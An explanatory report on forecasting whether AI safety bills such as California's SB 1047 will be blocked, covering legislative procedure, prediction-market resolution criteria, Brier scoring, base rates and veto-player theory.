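# Forecasting whether AI safety laws will be blocked

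## How an AI bill becomes law and how forecasters put odds on it

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required the developers of the largest AI models to write, publish and follow plans to prevent catastrophic harm. Both chambers of the state legislature had passed it by the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

For a month, the bill's fate depended on Newsom, who kept his view private. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, noted on 11 September that he had declined to take a position. He gave his main objection only in the letter that came with the veto, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), where he wrote that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. Even so, some people traded contracts on the outcome, some entered probabilities on forecasting sites, and some just announced their odds.

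This report covers forecasts of the chance that an AI safety law will fail. An "AI safety law" is, roughly, a law that tries to prevent severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Legislators usually define these models by the computing power or money used to train them. To judge such a forecast, a reader needs to know the stages at which a bill can fail and what exactly the forecast measures.

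### From committee to governor in California

A California bill starts when a member of the 40-seat Senate or the 80-seat Assembly introduces it. Members introduce thousands of bills a year, according to *How California Policies Are Made*, a guide from the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group. Each bill goes first to one or more policy committees that cover its subject, and then to an appropriations committee, which estimates its cost.

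If a bill's cost reaches a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate), the committee generally puts the bill on hold in its "suspense file". Twice a year the committee goes through the hundreds of bills in the file and quickly announces which ones will move on. The others cannot advance that year. Committee chairs typically give no public reason, and the real reason may not be cost. This stage is hard to forecast because a few people decide and the public record contains little about why.

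To pass on the floor, a surviving bill needs a simple majority of all seats, which is 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly. The other chamber then repeats the process and usually amends the bill. The first chamber must agree to any amendments. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, if the first chamber refuses, three members from each chamber meet to look for a compromise, which then goes back to both floors.

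SB 1047 took this route. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, it was substantially amended on 15 August, and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate then accepted the amended text by 30 to 9. Tech Policy Press's bill tracker dates that vote to 29 August.

The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. He generally has 12 days, but he has 30 for bills that arrive at the end of the session, usually about 750, according to *CA Legislative Explainer* by the Sacramento lobbyist Chris Micheli (2024). SB 1047 was one of these late bills, so forecasters in September knew the date by which the outcome would be settled.

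The legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. That requires 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had won enough votes for an override in the Senate and was six short in the Assembly, where 16 members had not voted either way, so an override looks at least arithmetically possible. But overrides in California are extremely rare, and a forecaster loses very little accuracy by treating the governor's decision as final.

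### From committee to president in Congress

The federal route is broadly similar, with one large difference in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. Each committee's chair picks the few that get a hearing or a "markup", the meeting at which members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the floor. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote, so scheduling one is a good sign for the bill.

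Many bills that reach the floor calendar are never taken up. In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills are. They can use a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Otherwise, the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, sets the terms for debate, and the bill needs a simple majority to pass.

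A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but ending debate on it takes three-fifths of the senators, usually 60 of 100. Opponents can use this rule twice, first when the majority moves to take up the bill and again before the final vote. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so a bill that every Republican supported would still have needed seven other senators to end debate, which few contested AI bills can count on.

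Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is rare. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends must start over.

A budget bill can pass the Senate without 60 votes through a special procedure called reconciliation. The law caps Senate debate under this procedure at 20 hours, so no vote to end debate is necessary and a simple majority is enough. However, under the Byrd rule, senators can have provisions struck out if they do not belong in a budget bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026).

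Congress can also affect state bills after they become law, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law override conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, where Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer this from the statute's structure and purpose. Implied preemption can apply even when a statute has a preemption clause. In a car safety case discussed in the Congressional Research Service's earlier edition of the report (2019), the Supreme Court held that the clause did not cover certain state claims but that federal law impliedly preempted them anyway. The chance that a governor signs a bill is therefore separate from the chance that the resulting law survives, and each needs its own forecast.

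### The forecasters

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Polymarket's users trade in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, while Kalshi is an American exchange supervised by the federal commodities regulator. Manifold works similarly but uses play money. Any user can open a question there, however obscure, so Manifold often has a market on a state bill that the real-money exchanges don't offer, though such a market may have only a handful of traders. The person who opened the question normally decides how it is resolved.

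Participants on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open enter probabilities instead of trading, and revise them as news comes in. Each site combines the entries into one crowd forecast. Good Judgment Open belongs to a company that grew out of psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on why some people forecast better than others.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which the American research organisation RAND ran for policy analysts, worked on the same principle. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University and continued as INFER at the University of Maryland. RAND relaunched it under its own name in September 2024 (*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024). The programme has since closed. Its online archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions.

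A crowd forecast depends partly on how the site combines individual forecasts. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), its crowd forecast started as a plain average, with a plan to give more weight over time to people with better records. A plain average can hide a split, such as 25 people near 10% and 25 near 90%. Participants also had to give a written reason with each forecast, which markets don't require of traders.

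Some individuals also state odds in public, including lobbyists, campaigners, researchers and newsletter writers. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, writes a newsletter that covers AI policy at great length, and his *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* answers the governor's letter passage by passage. People like this may know a bill far better than the average trader, but they also tend to want a particular result. An advocate who calls a bill doomed or nearly won may be trying to influence donors and legislators as much as to inform them.

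### What a price or a percentage means

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a governor signs a bill, and nothing otherwise, trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of signature is 40% expects to get back an average of 40 cents for every 30 spent, so he buys. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% sells, or buys the opposite contract. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until neither side wants to trade further. By this reasoning, a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30%.

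A market price of about 30 cents can be imprecise. If the best offer to buy is 22 cents and the best offer to sell is 38, traders have not really settled on 30, and the last trade might have been at either end. In a market with a dozen participants, one enthusiast can move the price by ten points and leave it there for days.

Very low prices can overstate a bill's chances. Suppose almost everyone considers a bill dead, but the contract on its passage trades at 3 cents with a year left to run. Betting against the bill means tying up 97 cents for a year to gain 3, a return of about 3%, and a savings account may pay more. Traders therefore have little reason to push the price lower, and the bill's real chance of passing may be closer to zero. For all these reasons, a price is hard to interpret without its date and some idea of how many people were trading.

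A probability can't be interpreted without the exact question. Every serious platform attaches resolution criteria to a question, which are the written rules that decide whether it ends as yes or no. These rules can differ from what a reader assumes. For example, a California bill can become law without the governor's signature, so "Will the governor sign the bill?" could end as no even though the bill becomes law.

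The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. Congress pass a budget reconciliation bill* (2025) would resolve yes only if the House and the Senate passed the same reconciliation bill before 1 July 2025. The question opened on 23 May, the day after the House had passed President Trump's large tax and spending bill, and it drew 350 forecasts from 147 people. The final crowd forecast was 2%, and the answer was no, but Trump signed the bill into law on 4 July. The 2% was a good forecast of whether Congress would meet the deadline, but anyone who read it as the bill's chance of becoming law would have been badly wrong.

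A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases, and the set of cases chosen is the reference class. By the Congressional Research Service's count, Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills since 1980 and enacted 24. Excluding the 2025 bill leaves 23 of 28, or 82%, which is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the bill would eventually pass. Estimating whether it would pass by the deadline meant looking at how long past bills took. On average, those enacted became law 148 days after Congress adopted the budget resolution that starts the process. In 2025 Congress adopted the resolution only in April, which made meeting the deadline less likely.

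### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcome is known, the usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for forecasts that add no information. Some sites, including Good Judgment Open, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so the scoring method needs to be checked before comparing scores from different platforms.

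Squaring has a useful consequence. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states f, the score to expect on average is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from the randomness of the event itself, which the forecaster can't change. The first is smallest when f equals q, so the best strategy is to state the probability one believes. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

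Timing also affects the score, because a forecast made the evening before a deadline is far easier than one made three months earlier. The RAND site dealt with this by scoring people for each day a question was open and ranking them on a relative Brier score, which compares each person with the crowd.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, not from the outcome of a single bill. If an event given a 30% chance happens, 30% may still have been the right probability, since about three in ten such events should happen.

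Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If a governor vetoes 15% of the bills that reach him, someone who gives each one a 15% chance of being vetoed will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone tell which bills are more likely to be vetoed. The Brier score penalises this because it rewards forecasts that move towards 0 or 1 when there is good reason to.

Small samples are the harder problem. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance each, there is a more than 90% chance that between five and nine of them will happen. The forecaster would look overconfident if five happened and underconfident if nine did, but either result could be chance.

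## What counts as a blocked bill

Scoring a forecast that a bill will fail requires a definition of failure. In the broadest sense, a bill fails if it does not take effect in the form its supporters wanted. Hardly any forecasting questions use this definition. Most cover a single stage, such as the governor's signature, but a bill can fail before that stage or long after it.

A bill can be much more likely to fail than the odds of a governor's signature suggest. Suppose a governor has a 70% chance of signing a bill, and a signed bill has an 80% chance of surviving the courts, Congress and later action by its own legislature. The bill then has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance of taking effect and a 44% chance of failing, but a perfectly accurate market on the signature would show only a 30% chance of failure.

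### Six outcomes

A bill dies in the legislature if the two chambers never pass it, often without a vote. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Utah representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that year that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and that he plans to bring it back. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) reports that a veto threat stopped Connecticut's broad AI bill in 2024, so counting only vetoes understates governors' effect on AI bills. The Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three bills on police access to data as "postponed indefinitely", which in Colorado means the bills failed, though it sounds like a delay.

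A veto, such as Newsom's of SB 1047, is much easier to identify because it has a date and a letter.

Weakening before passage is probably the hardest outcome to define, since most bills change before they pass and people disagree about which changes matter. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, amended it in August 2024 after advice from industry. He removed the penalty for perjury and a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. This was a much bigger loss for people who wanted a dedicated regulator than for people who mainly wanted developers to write safety plans. Newsom then vetoed the amended bill, so one bill can have more than one of these outcomes.

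A preempted state law stays on the books, but federal law overrides all or part of it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas. In November the bill's co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This would override only state laws less protective than the federal one, so the same federal statute could block one state's law but not another's.

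A postponed law remains enacted, but its requirements take effect later than planned. Whether the delay counts as blocking the law depends on the forecasting question's deadline and on what opponents do with the extra time.

In the last outcome, the law is enacted but nobody can penalise a company for breaking it. MultiState noted that a federal judge blocked a California law on political deepfakes within weeks of Newsom signing it in 2024.

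### Colorado's AI Act under several definitions

In 2024 Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, which required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It shows how much answers about whether a single bill was blocked can differ, though it was not a frontier model law.

The act's duties were to start on 1 February 2026. In 2025 the legislature moved that date to 30 June 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal note *SB 25B-004* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. On 27 April a magistrate judge issued an order that kept the state from enforcing the act.

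A court order delayed enforcement of Colorado's AI law, but no judge had found any part of the law unconstitutional. Both xAI and the state's attorney general had asked for the order. The attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on a request for an injunction, which xAI had not yet filed. The law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes the order as blocking the law, which makes it sound stronger than it was.

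The legislature then replaced the act. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May, less than two weeks after it was introduced. The new version dropped the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discriminatory results but kept notices to consumers, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new duties take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the 2024 act will therefore never take effect.

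A 90% forecast that Colorado would enact an AI law in 2024 did well, but a 90% forecast that the 2024 act would be in force by July 2026 did badly. A forecast that Colorado would have some law on AI decisions in force in January 2027 may still prove correct. Of the six outcomes, enactment without enforcement is the closest match for the act, though not a neat one, because the state legislature repealed the act before it took effect.

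Some prediction markets have rules for such cases. A Polymarket contract on data centre bans, reproduced in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, resolves to "yes" once a ban is signed, regardless of when it takes effect or whether a court suspends it. Under a similar rule, Colorado's 2024 act would count as passed.

### How question wording chose the definition for SB 1047

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the rules for Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* (2024). A "yes" required SB 1047 to become law in a "substantively similar" form. A moderately weakened bill would still count as a "yes", but one so gutted that it did essentially nothing would count as a "no", with Mowshowitz judging which was the case. A different bill that did the same job would not count as a "yes".

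That exclusion mattered a year later, when California enacted SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Manifold's broader question, *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, covered any new state law primarily about AI safety and resolved "yes".

Polymarket's rules for SB 1047, which Struct (2024) reproduces, did not require the bill to keep its substance, so a gutted bill with the same number would apparently have counted. Under the rules, the market would stay open after a veto in case the legislature overrode it. But trading ended on 30 September, one day after Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature had 60 days to override. If it had done so in mid-October, SB 1047 would have become law after the Polymarket contract had already paid out on "no".

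The Metaculus question, copied in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), required the governor's signature, so it did not count a bill that became law without one. At one point before Newsom's decision, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* (2024) showed a 17% chance that he would sign and a 6% chance that he would let the deadline pass, allowing the bill to become law unsigned. Traders who accepted those figures should have priced "Will Newsom sign?" at 17% and "Will the bill become law?" at 23%.

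The narrowest version was Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* (2024), which would resolve "yes" only if the final text contained a "kill switch" requirement. The market's creator thought the bill might require developers to be able to shut down copies of their models run by other people, which would effectively ban open release. Commenters replied that the text had only ever covered copies the developer controlled. On 23 August the creator confirmed that a law limited to those copies would count as "no", so if the commenters were right, the market would have resolved "no" even if Newsom had signed the bill.

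### How preemption questions draw the line

On questions about preemption, supporters of state AI laws want the answer to be "no", the reverse of the usual case. The computer scientist Eric Neyman deliberately defined preemption broadly in his Manifold question *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025). A federal law counts if it overrides only some kinds of state AI regulation, or if it penalises states for regulating AI without forbidding them to. It still counts if it also introduces federal AI rules.

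Neyman excluded implied preemption, and he excluded executive orders because they are not laws. Under his criteria, the market could resolve "yes" because of a federal minimum standard that leaves the strictest state laws untouched, and it could resolve "no" even if a court threw out several of those laws.

### The "de facto ban" dispute

Neyman's clause about penalties dealt with a problem that had caused serious trouble on another market. The tax and spending bill that the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) would resolve "yes" if the bill passed with the moratorium still in it, and "no" if Congress removed the moratorium or the bill failed.

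Then Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the provision to get it past the Byrd rule. His version gave states federal broadband money only if they didn't regulate AI. A state could in principle refuse the money and regulate anyway, so traders asked whether the provision was still a moratorium.

The creator answered on 16 June that a provision would count as a de facto ban if its punishment was so severe that no state would realistically regulate, but not if it merely discouraged regulation. On 27 June the creator added that a penalty of $500 million or less per state would mean "no", while a penalty of $40 billion per state would need investigation but might mean "yes". If the result was too ambiguous, the market would probably resolve "N/A", which cancels the trades on Manifold.

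These figures resemble the two sums in the bill. The broadband programme, BEAD, had already committed $42.45 billion to the states, and the bill would have added $500 million. Cruz claimed that the condition applied only to the new money, while Senator Maria Cantwell said that it covered all $42 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Cantwell explained in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the bill let the federal agency in charge withdraw the committed money, and that the AI condition would apply when the agency committed it again.

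Proponents reasonably replied that the condition covered only money committed after the law passed, and that the agency had already committed the original $42.45 billion. Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* countered that limiting the condition to the new $500 million would have been simple if that had been the aim. LawAI's *The AI moratorium* concluded that the revised text could still affect both sums.

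The creator's thresholds did not settle the question, because they were per state and both sums in the bill were national totals. On Cruz's reading, the penalty was $500 million, an average of $10 million for each of the fifty states, so the answer was clearly "no". On Cantwell's, it was $42.45 billion, an average of about $850 million per state. That is above $500 million but far below $40 billion, and the creator had given no ruling for amounts in between. Manifold displays these rulings as automatic summaries of the creator's comments, so "per state" may be an error in the summary. If the creator meant national totals, the case for "yes" was much stronger, but it still depended on whose reading of the bill was correct.

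Losing funding may not be the right test of whether a bill is blocked. AI Frontiers argued that losing the broadband funds would be a major roadblock to state regulation even if the provision did nothing else. But a state with a large technology industry and good broadband might accept the loss, while a poor rural state might not.

An ambiguous penalty would have led to "N/A" and cancelled all trades, so the price should have reflected only the clear outcomes. Suppose traders saw a 10% chance of a clear ban, a 30% chance of an ambiguous penalty and a 60% chance of no penalty. The price should then have been 10 out of 70, or about 14%, although the chance of some federal penalty on state AI laws was 40%.

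On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the threshold was never needed to resolve the market. Shortly before the vote, the provision had changed again, to five years and $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*.

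Forecasters could also answer Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) and Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025). To test how much the wording mattered, the table applies each question to a hypothetical in which Congress passed the five-year version and Trump signed it on 4 July.

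| Question | What had to happen | Deadline | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | The Senate passes a moratorium of any length, including one tied to funding | Before 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| Metaculus | The bill becomes law with a moratorium of five years or more | Before July 2026 | Probably yes |
| Manifold, July 2025 deadline | The president signs "this provision", meaning the House's ten-year ban | Before 14 July 2025 | Unclear |
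| Manifold, ten-year moratorium | The bill passes with a ten-year ban or a penalty equivalent to one | Adjustable | Probably no |
| Manifold, Neyman's market | Congress passes a law that overrides or penalises state AI regulation | 3 January 2027 | Yes |

A later market, Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025), was designed to avoid the problem by counting a funding condition only if it is worth more than $10 billion. Its creator believed the 2025 proposal would have qualified, which is true only if Cantwell was right about how much money was at stake.

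### When different prices are both right

Gebele and Matthes (2026) compared over 100,000 events on ten real-money platforms in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*. They call two contracts equivalent if both pay out in exactly the same circumstances. One contract is a subset of another if it pays out only in some of the circumstances where the other does. "SB 1047 becomes law with a kill switch" is a subset of "SB 1047 becomes law", so it should never cost more.

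If "yes" cost more on the kill-switch contract than on the general one, a trader could make a safe profit. Suppose it cost 30 cents on the kill-switch contract and 25 cents on the general one. Buying "no" on the kill-switch contract for 70 cents and "yes" on the general one for 25 would cost 95 cents. The "no" would pay $1 if the bill failed, and the "yes" would pay $1 if it became law. But if "yes" cost 5 cents on the kill-switch contract and 60 cents on the general one, there would be no such profit, and both prices could be right.

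Contracts that look identical can resolve differently because of small differences in their rules. Gebele and Matthes found that Kalshi and Polymarket both offered bets on New York's highest temperature, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport.

Even equivalent contracts can trade at different prices. Gebele and Matthes found that prices in the most heavily traded sets of linked contracts typically stayed 2–4% away from where they should have been, after accounting for trading costs. A trader who buys opposite positions on two platforms can't cancel one against the other, so the money stays locked up until both contracts settle. The study left out play-money sites such as Manifold, where traders have even less reason to close a gap. A three-point difference between two sites is therefore weak evidence that their users disagree about a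 bill.

Timing can produce a much larger gap. Even on the same market, a price from early June 2025 and one from 30 June reflect different drafts of the moratorium. Two probabilities are comparable as estimates of the same thing only when their criteria, deadlines and forecast dates all match.

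## Base rates and veto points

Once forecasters have settled on an exact question, they usually start from a base rate. The share of bills that become law can range from about 1% to about 50%, depending on the legislature, what counts as a bill and how far the bills have already progressed.

### The share of bills that become law

Congress passes few of the bills its members introduce. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, counted 2,513 enacted bills among nearly 70,000 introduced between 2001 and 2015, just under 4%. The rate has since fallen. For 2023–2024, LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 275 completed measures out of 19,315, or 1.4%, though its totals may include resolutions. Counting before a Congress ends makes the rate look even lower. Two weeks before that Congress ended, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress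 on track to end as least productive* put the number of new laws at 137.

State legislatures pass a much larger share of their bills, averaging 28% in 2025 and 36.4% in states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, according to FiscalNote's *2025 state sessions recap*. Rates also seem stable over time. LexisNexis' *Why Some State Legislatures Pass More Bills* reports that they varied by less than 2% over four two-year periods, so a state's past rate should be a good guide to its next session. But both companies sell bill-tracking services and have an interest in legislatures looking predictable.

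About 40% of bills in California become law. *California Bills* (Micheli 2025) lists how many bills legislators introduced and governors signed or vetoed in each year since 1993. Its percentages for bills sent to the governor, relative to bills introduced that year, were 39% in 2023, 56% in 2024 and 38% in 2025. These single-year figures can mislead because a legislative session lasts two years, and a bill introduced in the first year can pass in the second. Across 2023 and 2024, legislators introduced 4,821 bills and sent 2,252 to Governor Newsom, and 1,907 became law.

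The rate is much lower in New York, where the governor signed 11% of the bills introduced in 2023–24, according to Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025). About half of the bills had a sponsor in only one chamber, so they had no chance of becoming law. Without those bills, the rate would be about 22%. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in both New York and California, so part of the gap comes from how freely members introduce hopeless bills. The gap therefore doesn't show that a serious bill is four times harder to pass in New York.

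Some counts also include more than bills. FiscalNote's figures for 2023, reported in Pluribus News' *Which states introduced and passed the most bills in 2023*, put the passage rate at 14% in New York and 48% in Texas, with 4,410 Texas laws. A total that high probably includes resolutions, which often just honour someone or express an opinion. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) found that about three-quarters of state resolutions reached the floor, compared with just over a third of bills.

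State AI bills seem to pass less often than state bills in general. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or 11.6%. The count appeared in an analysis that argued for federal preemption, and a large number of state bills helps that argument, so an independent count would be a useful check.

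*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) sorted 386 bills into three themes, using a list kept by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as of 20 October 2025. Of the 114 bills on responsible governance, 44 (38.6%) had passed. The share was 15.5% for transparency and trust, the largest theme, and lower for protection of the individual. The text gives no overall rate, but if each bill belongs to one theme, these figures put it between about 17% and 22%. CCIA's list is three times as long, so it probably includes more bills that mention AI in passing or never had serious support. Neither count was final, and 80% of the transparency bills were still pending.

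A forecast for a frontier model bill depends heavily on which theme's base rate it starts from. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills passed easily because they mostly concerned how governments run their own operations. SB 1047 would have put duties on large companies, so the transparency bills are a closer match, and their rate of roughly 15% is a better starting point than the governance bills' 39%. California's general rate of 40% supports a higher estimate for a bill there, but Denford and colleagues found that AI bills tended not to pass in rich states with Democratic-leaning voters, and guessed that local tech companies slow them down. Any starting estimate between 15% and 40% would be defensible. With a range that wide, news about the particular bill should soon matter more than the base rate.

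### Why the odds rise after committee

Most bills in Congress die in committee. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, followed 51,762 House bills from 1993 to 2011. Only 13.2% survived committee, but nearly 90% of those that reached floor debate passed. Thomas and Grofman, in *Determinants of legislative success*, also wrote that the committee stage appears to be the most important screening step.

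A bill's odds improve when it leaves committee, partly because it has one fewer obstacle ahead but mostly because committees select the stronger bills. They tend to approve bills that already have powerful support and filter out those that members introduced only to make a point. In the Congress that began in 2003, when Republicans held the House, committees approved 21% of Republican members' bills and 5.9% of Democrats'. Forcing a weak bill out of committee would therefore not give it a 90% chance on the floor.

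Massachusetts is close to a test of this. Nearly all bills there leave committee in their first chamber, even some that the committee recommends rejecting, according to LexisNexis, but only a small percentage then win a floor vote.

Leaving committee doesn't guarantee a floor vote in Congress either. The forecasting site 535.fyi estimates a bill's chance of becoming law by multiplying its chances at each stage. In April 2026 a House committee voted 37 to 7 for a bill to promote exports of American AI technology. In June, 535.fyi's *H.R. 6996 — Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act* (2026) gave the bill a 7% chance of reaching a floor vote, a 99% chance of passing if it got one, and a 17% chance of then getting past the Senate and the president. Its overall chance of becoming law was therefore about 1%. Yano and colleagues' figure of nearly 90% applies only to bills that reach the floor, so using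 it here would greatly overstate this bill's chances.

The second chamber also stops many bills. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, looked at bills that the House passed between 2017 and 2023. In each of the three Congresses, 28% became laws in their own right, while 56–61% died without any action in the Senate.

Another 7–12% became law inside other bills, typically large packages such as the annual defence bill. That share grew with each Congress, and the number of Senate bills that got past committee and then became law this way rose from 36 in the first of these Congresses to 102 in the third. A prediction market on a named AI bill would usually resolve "no" in such a case, even though the bill's supporters had got what they wanted.

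### Veto players and pivotal votes

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis offered a general explanation of why laws are hard to change. A veto player is a person or body, such as a governor or a legislative chamber, whose agreement is needed to change the law. Each one rejects any proposal it likes less than the current law. Tsebelis predicted that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

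Suppose AI rules can be ranked from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest), and a state currently has none. The legislature's first choice is 6 and the governor's is 3. The governor would sign a bill at 5 because it is two steps from his first choice, while having no rules is three steps away. He would veto a bill at 7, which is four steps away.

If a committee chair whose ideal is 2 can also stop any bill, she blocks the bill at 5, because it is three steps from her ideal and current law is only two. Nothing stricter than 4 can then pass. A chair whose ideal was 4 would make no difference, since she would accept every bill that the governor accepts. The number of veto points is therefore not enough to predict a bill's chances, because an additional one matters only if the person there would reject a bill that everyone else would accept.

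Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to Congress in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). If the 100 senators are lined up from the one who wants the fewest AI rules to the one who wants the most, supporters of stricter rules must win over everyone down to the 41st senator, because ending debate takes 60 votes. Supporters of looser rules must win over everyone up to the 60th. If current law already lies between what those two senators want, any change makes one of them worse off, and that senator and the 40 beyond can block it. The president's veto can widen this zone of deadlock, because overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber.

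The 60-vote rule can greatly reduce a bill's chance of passing the Senate. For a federal contracting bill that had already passed the House, 535.fyi's *H.R. 5235 — Skills-Based Federal Contracting Act of 2025* estimated a 94% chance of a simple majority in the Senate and a 55% chance of 60 votes.

Veto points protect existing law. When a state has no rules for frontier models, every veto point in its legislature helps the companies that oppose such rules. Once the state has enacted them, a company that wants Congress to override them needs a bill to get past the House, the Senate and the president. The obstacles that stop most federal AI safety bills should therefore also stop most attempts at federal preemption.

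The theory can indicate whether a law is more or less likely to be blocked, but it does not give a probability. Using it also requires knowing what each player will accept, and Newsom, for example, did not announce his decision on SB 1047 until he vetoed it. The theory assumes that preferences are fixed, although a serious accident could change those of several players at once.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, tracked 98 randomly chosen issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed at all on about six in ten of them, but the changes that did occur were usually substantial. They found only a weak link between a side's money and its success, partly because rich and poor groups often lobbied on the same side.

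A 40% chance of change on an issue is consistent with only 1–4% of federal bills becoming law, because one issue can produce dozens of bills over several years and only one of them has to pass. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. A forecaster should have given a much higher probability to California ever regulating frontier models than to SB 1047 becoming law.

### Multiplying the stages

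A bill's chance of becoming law is the product of its chances at each stage:

P(law) = P(passes first chamber) × P(passes second, given the first) × P(signed, given both)

The formula is exact except for veto overrides and bills that become law unsigned. The conditions "given the first" and "given both" are the difficult part, because the second number must be the chance that a bill passes the second chamber once it has passed the first.

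Multiplying the historical rates for each stage gives an estimate of the share of US House bills that become law. If 13.2% survive committee, 90% of those pass the House and 28% of those become law, the estimate is 3.3%. Nay found that 4.3% of House bills became law between 2001 and 2015. The figures are reasonably close, given that the stage rates come from different years and the calculation doesn't account for bills that are approved in committee but never get a floor vote.

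People often estimate a bill's chances at each stage separately and forget to condition on it having passed the earlier stages. Suppose a bill seems to have an 80% chance at each of three stages. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

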